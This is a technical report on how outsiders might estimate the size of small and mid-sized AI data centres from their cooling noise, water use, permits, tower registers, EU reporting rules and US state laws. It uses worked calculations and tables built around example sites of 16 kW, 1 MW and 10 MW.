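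The pattern of the sound is more informative than its loudness. An AI site's cooling noise usually continues through nights and weekends, when offices and shops go quiet. It can still drop on a cold night because the fans slow down, even if the computers are just as busy.

Fans also produce a tone as their blades pass a fixed point. Its frequency in hertz is the number of blades multiplied by the revolutions per minute, divided by 60. A fan with six blades turning 1,180 times a minute hums at 118 Hz. Bray and Dominici describe how a noise consultancy used this relation to work out the likely type and speed of the fans at a data centre near Williston, North Dakota, without visiting the site. The consultancy started from a 118 Hz tone it found in the audio of a television broadcast.

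That tone is very close to the 120 Hz hum of transformers on the North American grid, which is the same whatever kind of business they supply. To distinguish the two, an analyst needs equipment that can separate frequencies a hertz or so apart. A presentation to Prince William County, Virginia (2024) called tones at 140, 730 and 1,200 Hz the "fingerprint" of one data centre. Such a pattern could help an inspector trace a hum to a particular building, but not identify the computers inside.

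Low tones are also the ones neighbours are most likely to hear indoors, because air absorbs little of their energy, they bend around barriers, and walls and windows block them poorly. A-weighting gives low frequencies less weight, so a site can comply with a limit in dB(A) and still keep people awake.

### Complaints and measurements since 2024

The clearest case of a noisy site below 10 MW is a bitcoin mine in Stokmarknes, in northern Norway. It used about 80 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 9 MW on average, according to The Block's *Residents of a Norwegian town complained about a Bitcoin mine's noise* (2024). Sound barriers installed in 2022 did not end the complaints, and the mine closed in September 2024 when its temporary permit ran out. ForkLog reports that residents had campaigned against the mine for three years, and that it had paid 20% of the area's grid fees. After it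 closed, household electricity bills rose by about $300 a year. In a town that small, the neighbours almost certainly noticed a 9 MW site, and the power company certainly knew about it.

Noise differed widely between two cryptocurrency mines in Arkansas. Little Rock Public Radio's *Residents of two Arkansas towns fight against crypto mines* (2024) reports that residents near Greenbrier sued the operator of one, alleging a constant whine of 60 to 70 dB at their homes. CBS News' *Cryptocurrency is making lots of noise, literally* reports 17,000 computer fans there and quotes a neighbour whose highest reading was 82 dB. A typical mining machine has four fans and draws a little over 3 kW, so the site would draw roughly 14 MW. At the second mine, in DeWitt, reporters measured only 40 to 50 dB, while passing cars reached 70 to 80 dB. The Little Rock Public Radio article adds that the Greenbrier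 mine became quieter after the lawsuit, possibly just because winter had arrived.

Much larger sites do not always produce higher readings. A county-funded study measured about 60 dB close to the fence of a 300 MW bitcoin mine in Granbury, Texas, and 35 to 53 dB in neighbourhoods within a mile, according to The Texas Tribune. Residents had recorded levels just under 85 dB. The company that did the study could not confirm that the mine was running normally during the October 2024 measurements, so the lower figures may not be typical.

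The most quoted noise range for data centres comes from Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC. Its *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) found 40 to 59 dB at sites that had drawn complaints, according to *Cutting Through the Noise on Data Centers* (2026), published by the business lobby NC Chamber. Figures collected by Bray and Dominici show that new fans alone cut the noise at homes near one Amazon site in Virginia from about 58–65 to 48–55 dB(A), a tenfold drop in sound energy.

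Most of this evidence is poor. Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed measurements for any named large US data centre, and many of the published numbers come from residents' own uncalibrated meters. Quiet sites rarely enter the record because nobody complains about them. Even a professional survey of a Microsoft data centre near Sydney could not isolate the site's noise at the nearest homes, because traffic and other industry were louder. Noise from a 1 MW site on an industrial estate would be at least as hard to isolate.

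Complaints also don't always produce an official record. EESI, a US environmental policy institute, points out that most local noise rules were written for rowdy parties and that most complaints about data centres lead to no action. JLARC has recommended that Virginia let local governments require sound studies before they approve a data centre.

### What noise studies disclose

The noise studies that operators submit to planning authorities can be more useful to a verifier than the noise itself. To predict the sound at nearby homes, a consultant has to list the outdoor machines. The *Plant Noise Breakout Assessment* for a small data centre on the Isle of Man, filed in 2013, includes a site plan and the sound power of each machine. The machines running in normal operation were four air-conditioning condensers, one dry cooler, two pumps and a transformer. An inspector could check that list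 against an aerial photograph.

Apex Acoustics' *Green Mountain Data Centre Stage 3 Acoustic Report* specifies the new equipment that an existing data centre in Romford, east London, would need to meet a noise condition in its planning permission. The report is on a public file, but its main purpose was to tell contractors what to supply.

British studies compare a site's noise with the measured background level. Under the standard method, described in SLR Consulting's *Avonmouth Noise Impact Assessment* (2026), the consultant adds up to 6 dB if the sound has a noticeable tone. A total about 10 dB above the background suggests a significant adverse impact. In the middle 1 MW case, adding 4 dB for a clear tone would raise the level from 46 to 50 dB(A), which is 15 dB above a quiet night-time background of 35 dB(A). The operator would probably need quieter chillers or a screen to get permission.

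The Avonmouth study covers 32 backup generators but no chillers or coolers, because England's Environment Agency regulates only the generators and their associated equipment. Anyone looking for the cooling equipment would have to check the local planning file. There may be no noise study for the 16 kW site, or for a 1 MW site whose owner moved into a factory that already had chillers.

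## How much water does a small site use?

A site that cools by evaporation needs about 2 litres of water for every kilowatt-hour its computers draw. At 10 MW, that is as much as about 900 American homes use indoors, and a water company would almost certainly notice it. With dry coolers or air-cooled chillers, the same site needs almost no water. The smaller example sites would probably use dry equipment, so high water use is mainly a sign of sites near the top of the size range.

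### Withdrawal and consumption

Water "use" can mean withdrawal, which is all the water a site takes in, or consumption, which is the part it does not return, usually because the water has evaporated. The rest goes down the drain or back to a river.

Water withdrawal and consumption can differ widely. Suppose the 1 MW example site pumped river water through a heat exchanger, warmed it by 10 °C and returned it. The site would withdraw about 2,060 cubic metres a day and consume almost nothing. With a cooling tower, it would withdraw about 47 cubic metres a day and consume 35. The river-cooled design would withdraw about 44 times as much water but consume less, so a regulator's ranking of the two designs would depend on which figure was used.

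Data centres that evaporate water consume an unusually large share of what they withdraw. Han and colleagues calculated shares of 72–91% for five large US operators from the companies' disclosures. They put the share at 5–15% for homes, about 10% for offices and around 20% for factories.

### From heat to cubic metres

Evaporating a kilogram of water in a cooling tower absorbs about 2.45 megajoules. A heat load of 1 MW comes to 86,400 megajoules a day, so if evaporation carries all of it away:

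86,400 ÷ 2.45 ≈ 35,300 kg, or about 35 cubic metres a day

The tower needs more make-up water than this, because the operator also drains blowdown to limit the build-up of minerals. Let C be the number of times more concentrated the minerals are in the tower than in the supply. When C is steady, the blowdown removes minerals as fast as the make-up brings them in, so the make-up must be C times the blowdown. The make-up also has to replace the evaporated water, E, which gives:

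Make-up = E + blowdown = E × C/(C − 1)

With C = 4, the 1 MW site needs 47 cubic metres (12,400 US gallons) of make-up a day and drains 12 cubic metres of it. It needs 71 cubic metres a day with C = 2 and 40 with C = 8. Chemical treatment allows a higher C, but make-up cannot fall below the 35 cubic metres that evaporate each day.

| Site | Evaporation per day | Blowdown per day | Make-up per day | US homes with the same indoor use |
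|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kW | 0.56 m³ | 0.19 m³ | 0.75 m³ (200 gallons) | 1.4 |
| 1 MW | 35 m³ | 12 m³ | 47 m³ (12,400 gallons) | 90 |
| 10 MW | 353 m³ | 118 m³ | 470 m³ (124,000 gallons) | 900 |

The last column uses Masanet's figure of 138 gallons a day for an average home's indoor use. The first row is hypothetical, since Masanet notes that a small server room in an office building may have no water use of its own. Even if the 16 kW site did evaporate water, it would add about one household's use, which would be hard to notice on most commercial buildings' water bills.

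Real towers can evaporate less or more water than the formula predicts. In cold weather, some of the heat warms the air instead of evaporating water. With outdoor air at 0 °C and exhaust at 25 °C, as in the winter plume example, a tower evaporates about 60% of the calculated amount. On the 40 °C desert afternoon, a tower with exhaust at 30 °C cools the air as well as the water, so it evaporates about 20% more than calculated. A chiller between the servers and the tower adds its compressor's heat, which increases the load by perhaps 15 to 25%.

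A tower metered at 47 cubic metres of water in one day could therefore be releasing between about 0.6 and 1.9 MW of heat, depending on the weather and on C. A full year of readings and a sample of the tower water to determine C would narrow the range considerably.

### Who else uses this much water?

The city of Lebanon, Indiana, has agreed to supply water to several organisations planning to build in the same development district. Han and colleagues collected the agreed amounts, which can be compared with the figures for the example sites. These are contractual allocations rather than meter readings, so actual use may be lower.

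| User | Average, US gallons a day | Peak, US gallons a day |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 11,400 | 34,200 |
| *1 MW site with a tower* | *12,400* | |
| Cold store | 100,000 | 135,000 |
| *10 MW site with towers* | *124,000* | |
| Housing (387 dwelling units) | about 193,500 | about 288,000 |
| Smaller drug plant | 513,000 | 750,000 |
| Larger drug plant | 1,582,000 | 1,676,000 |

A hotel or laundry can use as much water as the 1 MW site, which uses 12,400 gallons a day. A hotel would use that much with 124 occupied rooms at 100 gallons per room a day. A laundry would use it by washing about 2.8 tonnes of linen a day at 2 gallons per pound. These rates are rough assumptions, but they suggest that this is an ordinary amount of water for a business.

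A water bill that size would attract no attention at a hospital, but it should at a warehouse with ten employees. A tower that cools a constant load also uses water through nights and weekends, when most laundries and many factories use less.

Comparing a customer's water supply with its wastewater helps show that it evaporates water, but not why. The Lebanon cold store is expected to discharge 33,500 of its 100,000 gallons a day, so it would consume about two-thirds of its supply. That is close to the 75% that a data centre cooling tower with C = 4 consumes, and both facilities run around the clock.

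### Measured water use per kilowatt-hour

Data centre operators report water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity. The 1 MW site uses 24,000 kilowatt-hours a day, so its 47 cubic metres of make-up water give a WUE of 1.96 litres per kilowatt-hour. Evaporation alone accounts for 1.47 litres per kilowatt-hour.

Published figures do not always make clear which of these they measure. Masanet explains that one category of the international standard counts all the water entering a site, while another subtracts water that leaves for certain kinds of reuse. The industry's original 2011 definition was only "annual water usage". For a tower with C = 4, counting make-up water instead of evaporation alone raises the result by a third.

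The closest match to the calculation comes from a large company that rents out data centre space. Its evaporatively cooled sites averaged 1.55 litres per kilowatt-hour in 2024, according to Han and colleagues. Most published averages are much lower. The 12 operators in Han and colleagues' study had US averages between 0.06 and 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour, and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's large border and security databases, cites an EU average of 0.32.

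| Sites | WUE, litres per kWh | A 10 MW site at that rate, US gallons a day |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated make-up, C = 4 | 1.96 | 124,000 |
| One company's evaporatively cooled sites (Han and colleagues) | 1.55 | 98,000 |
| Highest of 12 US operators' averages (Han and colleagues) | 1.36 | 86,000 |
| EU average (eu-LISA) | 0.32 | 20,000 |
| Iowa campus that sprays water on hot days (Han and colleagues) | 0.19 | 12,000 |
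| Lowest of 12 US operators' averages (Han and colleagues) | 0.06 | 3,800 |

Cooling type explains most of the spread in water use. A company's average combines sites that evaporate water all year, sites that do so for a few weeks and sites that never do, so it is a poor guide to any single building. Multiplying that average by a suspected site's power would be little better than guessing the site's water use.

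Water use also depends on climate and season. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) notes that warmer or more humid conditions can raise water consumption for the same computing load. In warm weather, there are fewer hours when outdoor air can cool the equipment without evaporation, and some operators also avoid using humid air. For a data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, with cooling towers and a nearly constant load, Han and colleagues calculated that the WUE in the peak month of 2019 was 1.46 times the average.

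Small sites may use less water per kilowatt-hour than large ones. In data reported to the EU, the Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for a sustainable internet, found that water use per unit of power rose with the size of the data centre. This may be because cooling towers are worth their cost only at larger sites. The evidence is incomplete, though, because only about 770 facilities, some 36% of those eligible, took part in the reporting, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*.

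One of the few small sites with measured water use is the computing centre of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Golden, Colorado. It covers 930 square metres and uses warm-water liquid cooling without chillers. *Thermosyphon Cooler Hybrid System for Water Savings* describes how the laboratory added a dry cooler in 2016 to handle part of the cooling tower's heat load. This saved 4,400 cubic metres of water in the first year and cut water use by about half, so the site would otherwise have used around 8,800 cubic metres. By the formula above, that corresponds to a heat load of about 0.5 MW. An outsider with only the water bill would have concluded that the load had fallen to 0.25 MW, although only the cooling equipment had changed.

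Some published figures are too high for heat from the computers alone to explain. Han and colleagues cite monthly peaks above 9 litres per kilowatt-hour in Arizona. Evaporating 9 litres of water absorbs 22 megajoules, six times the heat that a kilowatt-hour of computing produces. Leaks, heavy blowdown, or sprays cooling large amounts of hot outdoor air could account for the extra water.

Similarly, *Seeing Through the Mist*, from the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), quotes an estimate of 416,395 cubic metres a year for a data centre of 1 to 5 MW. The formula gives about 86,000 cubic metres even at 5 MW. A verifier who used the published estimate as a benchmark would expect nearly five times too much water, and might wrongly clear a 5 MW site because its water bill, though normal for its size, looked too low.

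### Closed loops with a large reserved supply

Filling a closed loop takes little water. Masanet's estimate for a 100 MW data centre scales down to 5 to 15 cubic metres for the 1 MW site, which is at most eight hours of make-up water for a cooling tower. But if the outdoor coolers use sprays, the operator has to secure enough water for the hottest day of the year.

Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, planned for 1 gigawatt, is an extreme case. Meta says a closed loop will recirculate the same water and the site will use none for most of the year. Yet its agreement with the city reserves a peak supply of 8 million US gallons a day, almost a third of the new capacity planned for the district. Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* that the city's expansion should take six years to reach the full amount.

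The agreement also lists an average of 4 million gallons a day, but Han and colleagues think this figure is probably an administrative placeholder. Meta's existing US data centres withdraw 0.20 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 1 gigawatt site would average 1.27 million gallons a day, so the reserved peak would be at least 6.3 times the average.

The reservation comes to 8,000 gallons a day per megawatt, about two-thirds of what the formula gives for a tower that evaporates all the heat. That is plausible for a site that relies heavily on sprays during a heatwave, if the reservation includes some margin. A 10 MW site with the same design would reserve 80,000 gallons a day but average no more than 12,700. Over a year, its water use would be similar to the Lebanon hospital's, and on the hottest days it would approach the cold store's.

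The peaking factor is the ratio of water use on the highest day to use on the average day. It is usually 1.5 to 2.5 for a water system's customers other than data centres, combined. Han and colleagues estimate about 2.2 for data centres with cooling towers and 6.5 for the Iowa campus that uses sprays. The requested peak is 30 times the average at a planned Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where cooling needs water for at most 480 hours a year.

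A sharp summer peak may therefore distinguish a data centre with sprays better than its yearly total. In West Des Moines, Iowa, the water company publishes monthly figures for its largest customers. The data centre's highest month was 4.3 times its average, well above the ratio for any other large customer. This comparison excludes August 2023 for a corporate campus, which used more than ten times its average that month, probably because of construction. Verifiers would need several summers of data to avoid such false alarms.

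A large water reservation alone is weaker evidence, since the operator may never use the water or may not need it for cooling. Press reports said a developer in Port Washington, Wisconsin, wanted 1.2 million gallons a day to cool a data centre on the hottest days, but the developer later told the state that the water was for fighting fires.

### Water at the power plant

Generating electricity also uses water. Coal, nuclear and many gas plants boil water to drive turbines, then cool the steam, often by evaporation. Masanet collects estimates for different plants, ranging from zero to almost 5 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour. Withdrawals can exceed 200 litres per kilowatt-hour because some plants pump river water through once and return it.

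Estimates of hydropower's water use depend heavily on how analysts count evaporation from reservoirs. Masanet cites a US value of 84 litres per kilowatt-hour if all the evaporation is attributed to electricity. The value falls to about 4 litres if analysts subtract what would have evaporated without the dam and divide the rest between electricity and the reservoir's other uses, such as irrigation.

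In *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid*, Alston, Love and Haider (2026) modelled how the choice of cooling moves water use between a data centre and the power plants that supply it. They placed a hypothetical data centre with 200 MW of IT power in south-east Michigan. For every hour of a year, they calculated the cheapest way for the state's generators to meet demand, first without the data centre and then with it. The difference between the two cases was the extra output of each type of generator at each power plant. They multiplied this extra output by the water consumed per megawatt-hour and assigned the result to the plant's river basin.

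| Cooling | Electricity, TWh a year | Water on site, million m³ | Water at power plants, million m³ | Total water, million m³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled chiller | 3.08 | 6.45 | 4.48 | 10.93 |
| Outside air, with a water-cooled chiller as backup | 2.76 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 7.19 |
| Air-cooled chiller | 4.06 | 0.21 | 5.91 | 6.12 |

Replacing the water-cooled chiller with an air-cooled one cut on-site water use by 97% and total water use by 44%. Electricity use and the water consumed at power plants both rose by 32%, and the power plants' share of total water use went from 41% to almost 97%. The combined system used the least electricity, even though it ran on outside air for only a quarter of the year. Humidity, not heat, often limited its use of outside air. The researchers acknowledge that real operators could use more winter air by mixing it with warm exhaust.

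The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Alston and colleagues deliberately chose the worst efficiency in the published range for both chillers. Their totals imply a PUE of 1.76 with water cooling and 2.32 with air cooling, compared with the usual 1.1 to 1.8. The difference appears smaller at actual sites. Han and colleagues compare two Nevada data centres owned by the same company, and the one that mostly avoids evaporation had a PUE only 6.4 to 10.2% higher.

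All the water used for the 16 kW site might be consumed at the power plant. At the model's average of about 1.45 litres per kilowatt-hour, supplying the site's total demand of 26 kW would consume about 240 gallons a day, more than the hypothetical tower would have needed. No one could trace that water back to the site. Even a 10 MW site with the model's inefficient air-cooled chillers would add only 23 MW of demand in a state with 32,400 MW of generating capacity, and the extra water use would be spread over several plants.

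### Dry cooling and the electricity meter

Dry cooling gives a verifier less evidence from water use but more from electricity use. Scaled down to 10 MW, the Michigan results put on-site water use at 233,000 gallons a day with the water-cooled chiller and 7,600 with the air-cooled one, while average electricity demand rises from 17.6 to 23.2 MW. With the air-cooled chiller, the site would no longer stand out as one of the water company's larger customers.

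The gain in electricity evidence is often much smaller. With the Nevada difference and a PUE of 1.1, dry cooling would add about 0.7 to 1.1 MW at a 10 MW site. With warm liquid cooling it might add nothing, since Zhang and colleagues found almost the same yearly energy use with and without evaporation. The computers still draw 10 MW in every case, which is the part of the meter reading a verifier needs most.

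Electricity records are also easier to collect. Han and colleagues count about 3,000 power utilities and roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, and most of the water systems are small. Searching water accounts would require cooperation from many more organisations and would still miss every dry-cooled site.

Water use can still help check what an operator declares. If a site declared at 2 MW took 470 cubic metres a day for its towers all year, the operator would have to explain the source of the extra heat. A low water bill does not confirm the declaration, because it is compatible with any amount of computing.

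A low water bill is not suspicious, because operators have ordinary reasons to avoid evaporative cooling, commonly water shortage. Akinade and colleagues describe a data centre Google planned in Uruguay that would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. Google switched to air cooling after the country's worst drought in seven decades and public opposition to the plan.

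## What do water permits and public reports reveal?

An operator who installs cooling equipment usually leaves records with a utility, a local building office or an environmental agency. For sites of 1 MW and above, a verifier can use these records to find a name, an address and sometimes the capacity of the equipment. But few of the records mention computers, and only some are public. European Union reporting rules start at 500 kW of IT power, while most US data centre laws with a megawatt threshold start at 10 MW or more. The 16 kW site appears only in records that any small business might create.

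### Records that any business can create

| Record | Who holds it | What it states | Where it begins | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity connection and meter | Power company | Capacity requested, electricity used | Any customer | Rarely |
| Water account | Water company, often owned by a city | Volume supplied | Any customer | Sometimes, for the largest users |
| Withdrawal permit | Water or environmental agency | Source, purpose, permitted volume | Varies widely | Usually |
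| Wastewater permit | Sewer company or environmental agency | Volume, temperature, chemical limits | Often any discharge | Usually |
| Building and mechanical permits | Local government | Equipment, position, sometimes capacity | Most fixed commercial equipment | Often, but not always the drawings |
| Refrigerant log | The equipment's owner | Type and weight of refrigerant, leaks, repairs | A few kilograms in the EU | No |
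| Cooling tower register | Health, building or environmental authority | Address, owner, number of towers | Any tower in several places | Mostly |

The electricity account comes closest to what a verifier wants to know because it covers the computers as well as the cooling. An application for a new connection also states how much power the customer expects to need. The 16 kW site might not have to apply, since it needs about 26 kW and many small US businesses already have a 200-ampere, three-phase supply that can carry about 70 kW. A 1 MW site would normally need its own transformer.

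Special rules for large electricity customers have thresholds too high to cover small sites. The rules apply above 20 MW in Nebraska and Oregon and from 75 MW in Oklahoma, according to the Western States Water Council's *State Legislative Approaches to Data Centers* (2026). The largest example site would draw only 11 to 18 MW.

Water accounts are more often public. Many US cities name their largest water customers in their annual financial reports or in documents for bond investors. A 10 MW site with cooling towers could make the list in a small town but not in a large city. Some sewer utilities also give credits for water that evaporates, since they would otherwise charge for wastewater they never receive. Customers usually have to meter the tower's supply or its blowdown to claim a credit, so credit records separate cooling from the building's other water use.

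### Withdrawal and wastewater permits

Agencies issue withdrawal permits to whoever takes water from a river, lake or well. Data centres in the United States seldom do this themselves, because it requires environmental reviews and water rights and limits the choice of site. Han and colleagues found that operators rely mostly on treated water from public systems, so the permit is usually in the name of the water company, which also supplies many other customers.

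For the few sites with their own water source, the threshold for needing a permit or registration varies by place. England requires a licence above 20 cubic metres a day. A cooling tower using four-fold mineral concentration, as in the earlier water calculations, reaches that level at about 0.4 MW of heat. Minnesota requires a permit above 10,000 US gallons a day or a million gallons a year, which the 1 MW site would exceed with a tower. Ohio requires registration from a pumping capacity of 100,000 gallons a day, enough for a tower cooling about 8 MW. A dry-cooled site of any size considered here would fall below all three thresholds.

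Any US site that releases blowdown directly into a river or lake needs a federal or state discharge permit, whatever the volume, and anyone can read the permit and the monitoring reports. Most sites send blowdown to a sewer instead. Under federal rules, a sewer user counts as a "significant" industrial user partly based on whether it discharges at least 25,000 gallons of process wastewater a day. The 10 MW site would drain about 31,000 gallons a day, but the rules exclude cooling water that has not touched a product. Whether the site needs a permit can therefore depend on how the local sewer authority classifies blowdown.

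In England, a business needs the sewerage company's consent to put any trade effluent into a public sewer, and the company has to keep a register of consents that the public can inspect. A consent states the maximum daily volume and the permitted contents. An analyst could estimate a heat load of roughly 1 MW from a blowdown limit of 12 cubic metres a day, but would have to assume how concentrated the minerals in the water were. Consents also tend to allow more than a site expects to discharge, so the estimate may be too high.

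### Building permits and refrigerant logs

Building and mechanical permits can reveal dry-cooled sites, which water records miss. Local officials typically want to know what a contractor is installing, where it will stand and whether the roof can bear the weight. They may also receive an electrical plan, which could show a 2 MW supply for a building described as storage.

The model mechanical code that many US authorities follow exempts only very small refrigeration units from permits, so two new condensers at the 16 kW site would probably need one. The file might contain only the description "replace air conditioning", and a large city's building department handles thousands of such permits every year. An owner who moves servers into an office that already has enough cooling may not need a permit.

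Refrigerant rules apply to some of the smallest equipment. Under the EU's 2024 regulation on fluorinated gases, operators must check for leaks and keep records if a unit holds enough refrigerant to have the same warming effect as at least 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This threshold covers most common refrigerants. For R-410A, long a standard refrigerant in air conditioners, it is equivalent to 2.4 kg. A single condenser large enough for the 16 kW site might hold 4 kg and exceed the limit, but two smaller units with 2 kg each would not. For R-32, a newer refrigerant, the limit is 7.4 kg, so the single unit would also be exempt.

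The owner must keep this log for at least five years and show it to the authorities on request. An inspector can use it to check a unit's size and time in service, but can't search the logs of a whole city for unusual buildings. Italy and Poland have national databases of such equipment, which would make a search more practical. In the United States, a 2024 federal rule applies to many systems with at least 15 pounds (6.8 kg) of refrigerant, but it exempts residential and light commercial air conditioning, which would most likely include the smallest site's condensers.

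### Registers of cooling towers

Several governments register cooling towers because warm water in a poorly maintained tower can breed *Legionella* bacteria. People who inhale contaminated droplets from it can develop Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia. Health officials need to find every tower in a neighbourhood quickly during an outbreak, so the registers generally cover towers of any size.

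New York City created its register in 2015, after an outbreak in the South Bronx killed at least 12 people. The register covers towers and similar wet equipment that recirculates water and can release droplets. Owners report their name, the address and details of the equipment, including its cooling capacity, and the city publishes its inspection results. Capacity is the most useful entry for a verifier. A tower that removes 1 MW of heat has a capacity of about 227 cooling tower tons, which would be normal for a 10,000-square-metre office building but not for a small warehouse.

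Rules dating from 1992 require whoever controls a non-domestic building in England, Scotland or Wales to tell the local council about any cooling tower or evaporative condenser. The notice states the address, the person in control, and the number and position of the devices, but not their capacity. Many councils publish their lists or release them on request. A verifier would have to collect the lists from hundreds of councils and then measure the towers in aerial photographs.

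France regulates evaporative cooling equipment under its environmental rules. Owners of equipment that can release less than 3 MW of heat file a declaration, while larger installations need registration, which includes a public consultation. The 1 MW site would have to declare its tower, and the 10 MW site would have to register. The French files include the maximum heat output, so an analyst would not have to estimate it from the fans or water use.

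These registers cover some sites that water thresholds miss. A 1 MW site with a cooling tower takes 47 cubic metres of water a day, less than a fifth of the threshold in Utah's data centre law, but it would have to register in New York City. However, most sites of that size would probably use dry equipment and not appear in any tower register. Dry coolers with sprays may also fall outside the registers' definitions if they don't recirculate the water. Most entries belong to offices, hospitals and factories, so a register is most useful for checking a building that a verifier already has reason to suspect.

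### What the EU collects

The EU has the broadest reporting system that applies specifically to data centres. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators must report every year if their installed IT power demand is at least 500 kW. Installed demand is the total nominal power of all servers, storage and network equipment, whether or not they are busy. The 500 kW threshold corresponds to about 390 H100s, based on the 10.2 kW rating of an eight-chip server.

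Operators report on each site separately, even if they have several in the same country. Each report includes the site's owner, operator, municipality and opening date, along with its floor area, installed IT power, total energy use and the energy used by IT equipment. Operators also report water use, temperature settings, any reuse of waste heat and the types of refrigerant used. Moving a data centre into a shared office building does not remove the duty to report, but the floor area then covers only the computer rooms and their supporting equipment.

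A verifier with access to these reports could calculate a site's PUE and its average IT power. A site with 1 MW installed that reported 7 gigawatt-hours of IT energy over a year would have averaged 0.8 MW. An inspector could then compare that figure with the capacity of the outdoor cooling equipment.

The European Commission sees every report and each member state sees those from its own territory, but both must keep data on individual sites confidential. They publish only totals and averages for each country and for the EU, which the Commission also shows on an online dashboard. The underlying directive requires member states to make operators publish information about their own data centres, but it exempts trade secrets and other confidential business information, as well as data centres that exclusively serve defence or civil protection.

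The database is incomplete even for officials, because only about 36% of eligible sites took part in the reporting round described earlier. An unreported 1 MW site might therefore belong to an operator who is hiding it or to one of the many that failed to file.

Germany's 2023 Energy Efficiency Act went further, setting a threshold of 300 kW and creating a national register. The lower threshold would add sites with roughly 230 to 390 H100s, still far more than the 16 in the smallest example.

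### Public labels from 2027

On 21 September 2026, the European Commission published the final text of a revision, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). It would give individual sites a public label like those on household appliances. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had two months to examine the text before it could take effect. The first labels should appear in 2027.

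Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes a July draft of the scheme, in which each site would get one grade from A to G for PUE and another for WUE. An A for water would mean no more than 0.10 litres per kilowatt-hour, and a G would mean more than 1.00. The label would also cover energy sources, grid flexibility and readiness to supply waste heat. Reporting would remain compulsory from 500 kW, and smaller sites could join voluntarily.

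An analyst could use the water grade to decide what equipment to look for. A site that uses a cooling tower all year would probably get a G, because its make-up water comes to almost 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, while a fully dry site should get an A. The grades help to confirm a cooling method, but an analyst can't estimate computing capacity from them, because PUE and WUE are ratios and a 1 MW site and a 100 MW site can earn identical grades.

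The July draft also counts all fresh water, including river water and groundwater, whereas the earlier rules had a separate figure for drinking water. This would make it harder for sites with their own wells to get a good grade by leaving most of their water out of the calculation.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, would lift confidentiality only for the data shown on the label. It lists auditing as a topic for a later review, so for now a verifier would have to test operators' figures independently. Draft annexes prepared at the same time (European Commission, 2026) would replace the code for a site's municipality with one for a larger statistical region, typically home to 150,000 to 800,000 people. Officials would still have the owner's contact details, but the location entry alone would be much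 less useful for matching a report to a building.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, opposed the scheme on the day the Commission adopted it (Peters, 2026, *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*). Climate does affect both ratios, so a poor grade in southern Spain may reflect hot weather as much as poor design. This matters less to a verifier than to a customer choosing an efficient supplier, because even an unfair grade can reveal how a site is cooled.

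### US state laws

The United States has no equivalent national register, and its states' approaches differ widely. Masanet counts more than 120 local, state and federal policies on data centre water use introduced since January 2025. Many failed, and several that passed apply only to large or new sites.

| State and measure | What it does or would have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 93 | Disclosure of water use for a business licence | Vetoed, October 2025 |
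| California, three laws | Disclosure of water and other resources | Signed, September 2026 |
| California AB 2469 | Water supply assessments before permits that raise peak use | Pending in June 2026 |
| Colorado SB 102 | Yearly public water reports | Failed, 2026 |
| Florida | Water and electricity requirements for hyperscale sites | Signed, May 2026 |
| Idaho HB 895 | Closed-loop cooling or water from an existing public system | Signed, April 2026 |
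| Nebraska LB 1010 | Yearly water and electricity reports from 10 MW | Enacted |
| New Jersey | Water and energy reports every six months | Signed, August 2026, after an earlier veto |
| Oklahoma SB 259 | Limits on groundwater for evaporative cooling | Enacted |
| Oregon HB 3698 | Quarterly water and electricity reports | Failed |
| South Dakota SB 135 | Water limits and half-yearly reports from 10 MW | Signed, March 2026 |
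| Utah HB 76 | Yearly public withdrawal figures for large new sites | Enacted, 2026 |
| Vermont H.727 | Rules for data centres from 20 MW | Vetoed |
| Washington HB 2515 | Sustainability reports every three years from 20 MW | Failed |

Utah is unusual in publishing data centers' water withdrawals site by site. Under the Utah Legislature's *Data Center Water Transparency Amendments* (2026), the state posts the figures by 1 September each year. Operators must estimate their withdrawals at least 90 days before they start building. They can ask the state to keep other details confidential, such as plans for treating or reusing water. An operator who fails to report after a warning faces a fine of up to $100 a day, or $36,500 a year, which is small compared with the cost of even a 1 MW AI site.

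The law applies to a site only if it withdraws at least 75 acre-feet of water a year and its buildings cover at least 10,000 square feet (929 square metres). The Western States Water Council presents these as alternatives, but the act itself and the guidance in the Utah Division of Water Rights' *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting* require both. If either test were enough, the law could apply to a dry-cooled site because of its floor area alone.

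Seventy-five acre-feet a year averages 253 cubic metres a day, enough make-up water for towers releasing about 5.4 MW of heat. The 10 MW site would exceed this limit with towers, but not with sprays run only on hot days. Because the limit applies to the annual total, it doesn't capture the sharp summer peak in water use that makes a site with sprays stand out.

Two existing data centres in Utah illustrate how much water use depends on cooling. The bill's sponsor told legislators that the National Security Agency's centre in Bluffdale used about 23 million gallons a month and the Novva centre in West Jordan used about 85,000, according to the television station FOX 13. The first figure is about 11 times the law's threshold and the second is about 4% of it. The new rules apply only to data centres that begin operating on or after 1 July 2026, so neither site has to report under them.

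Nebraska and South Dakota use electricity instead to decide which sites their rules cover, so a dry-cooled site can't fall below the threshold by saving water. Nebraska requires sites of 10 MW or more to send yearly water and electricity figures to its Power Review Board. South Dakota's rules also start at 10 MW. Dakota Free Press' *Rhoden Signs Data Center Regs* (2026) describes half-yearly reports of average water use and a requirement to certify that the site has stayed within state limits. Both states' rules would cover the largest example site but not the 1 MW site.

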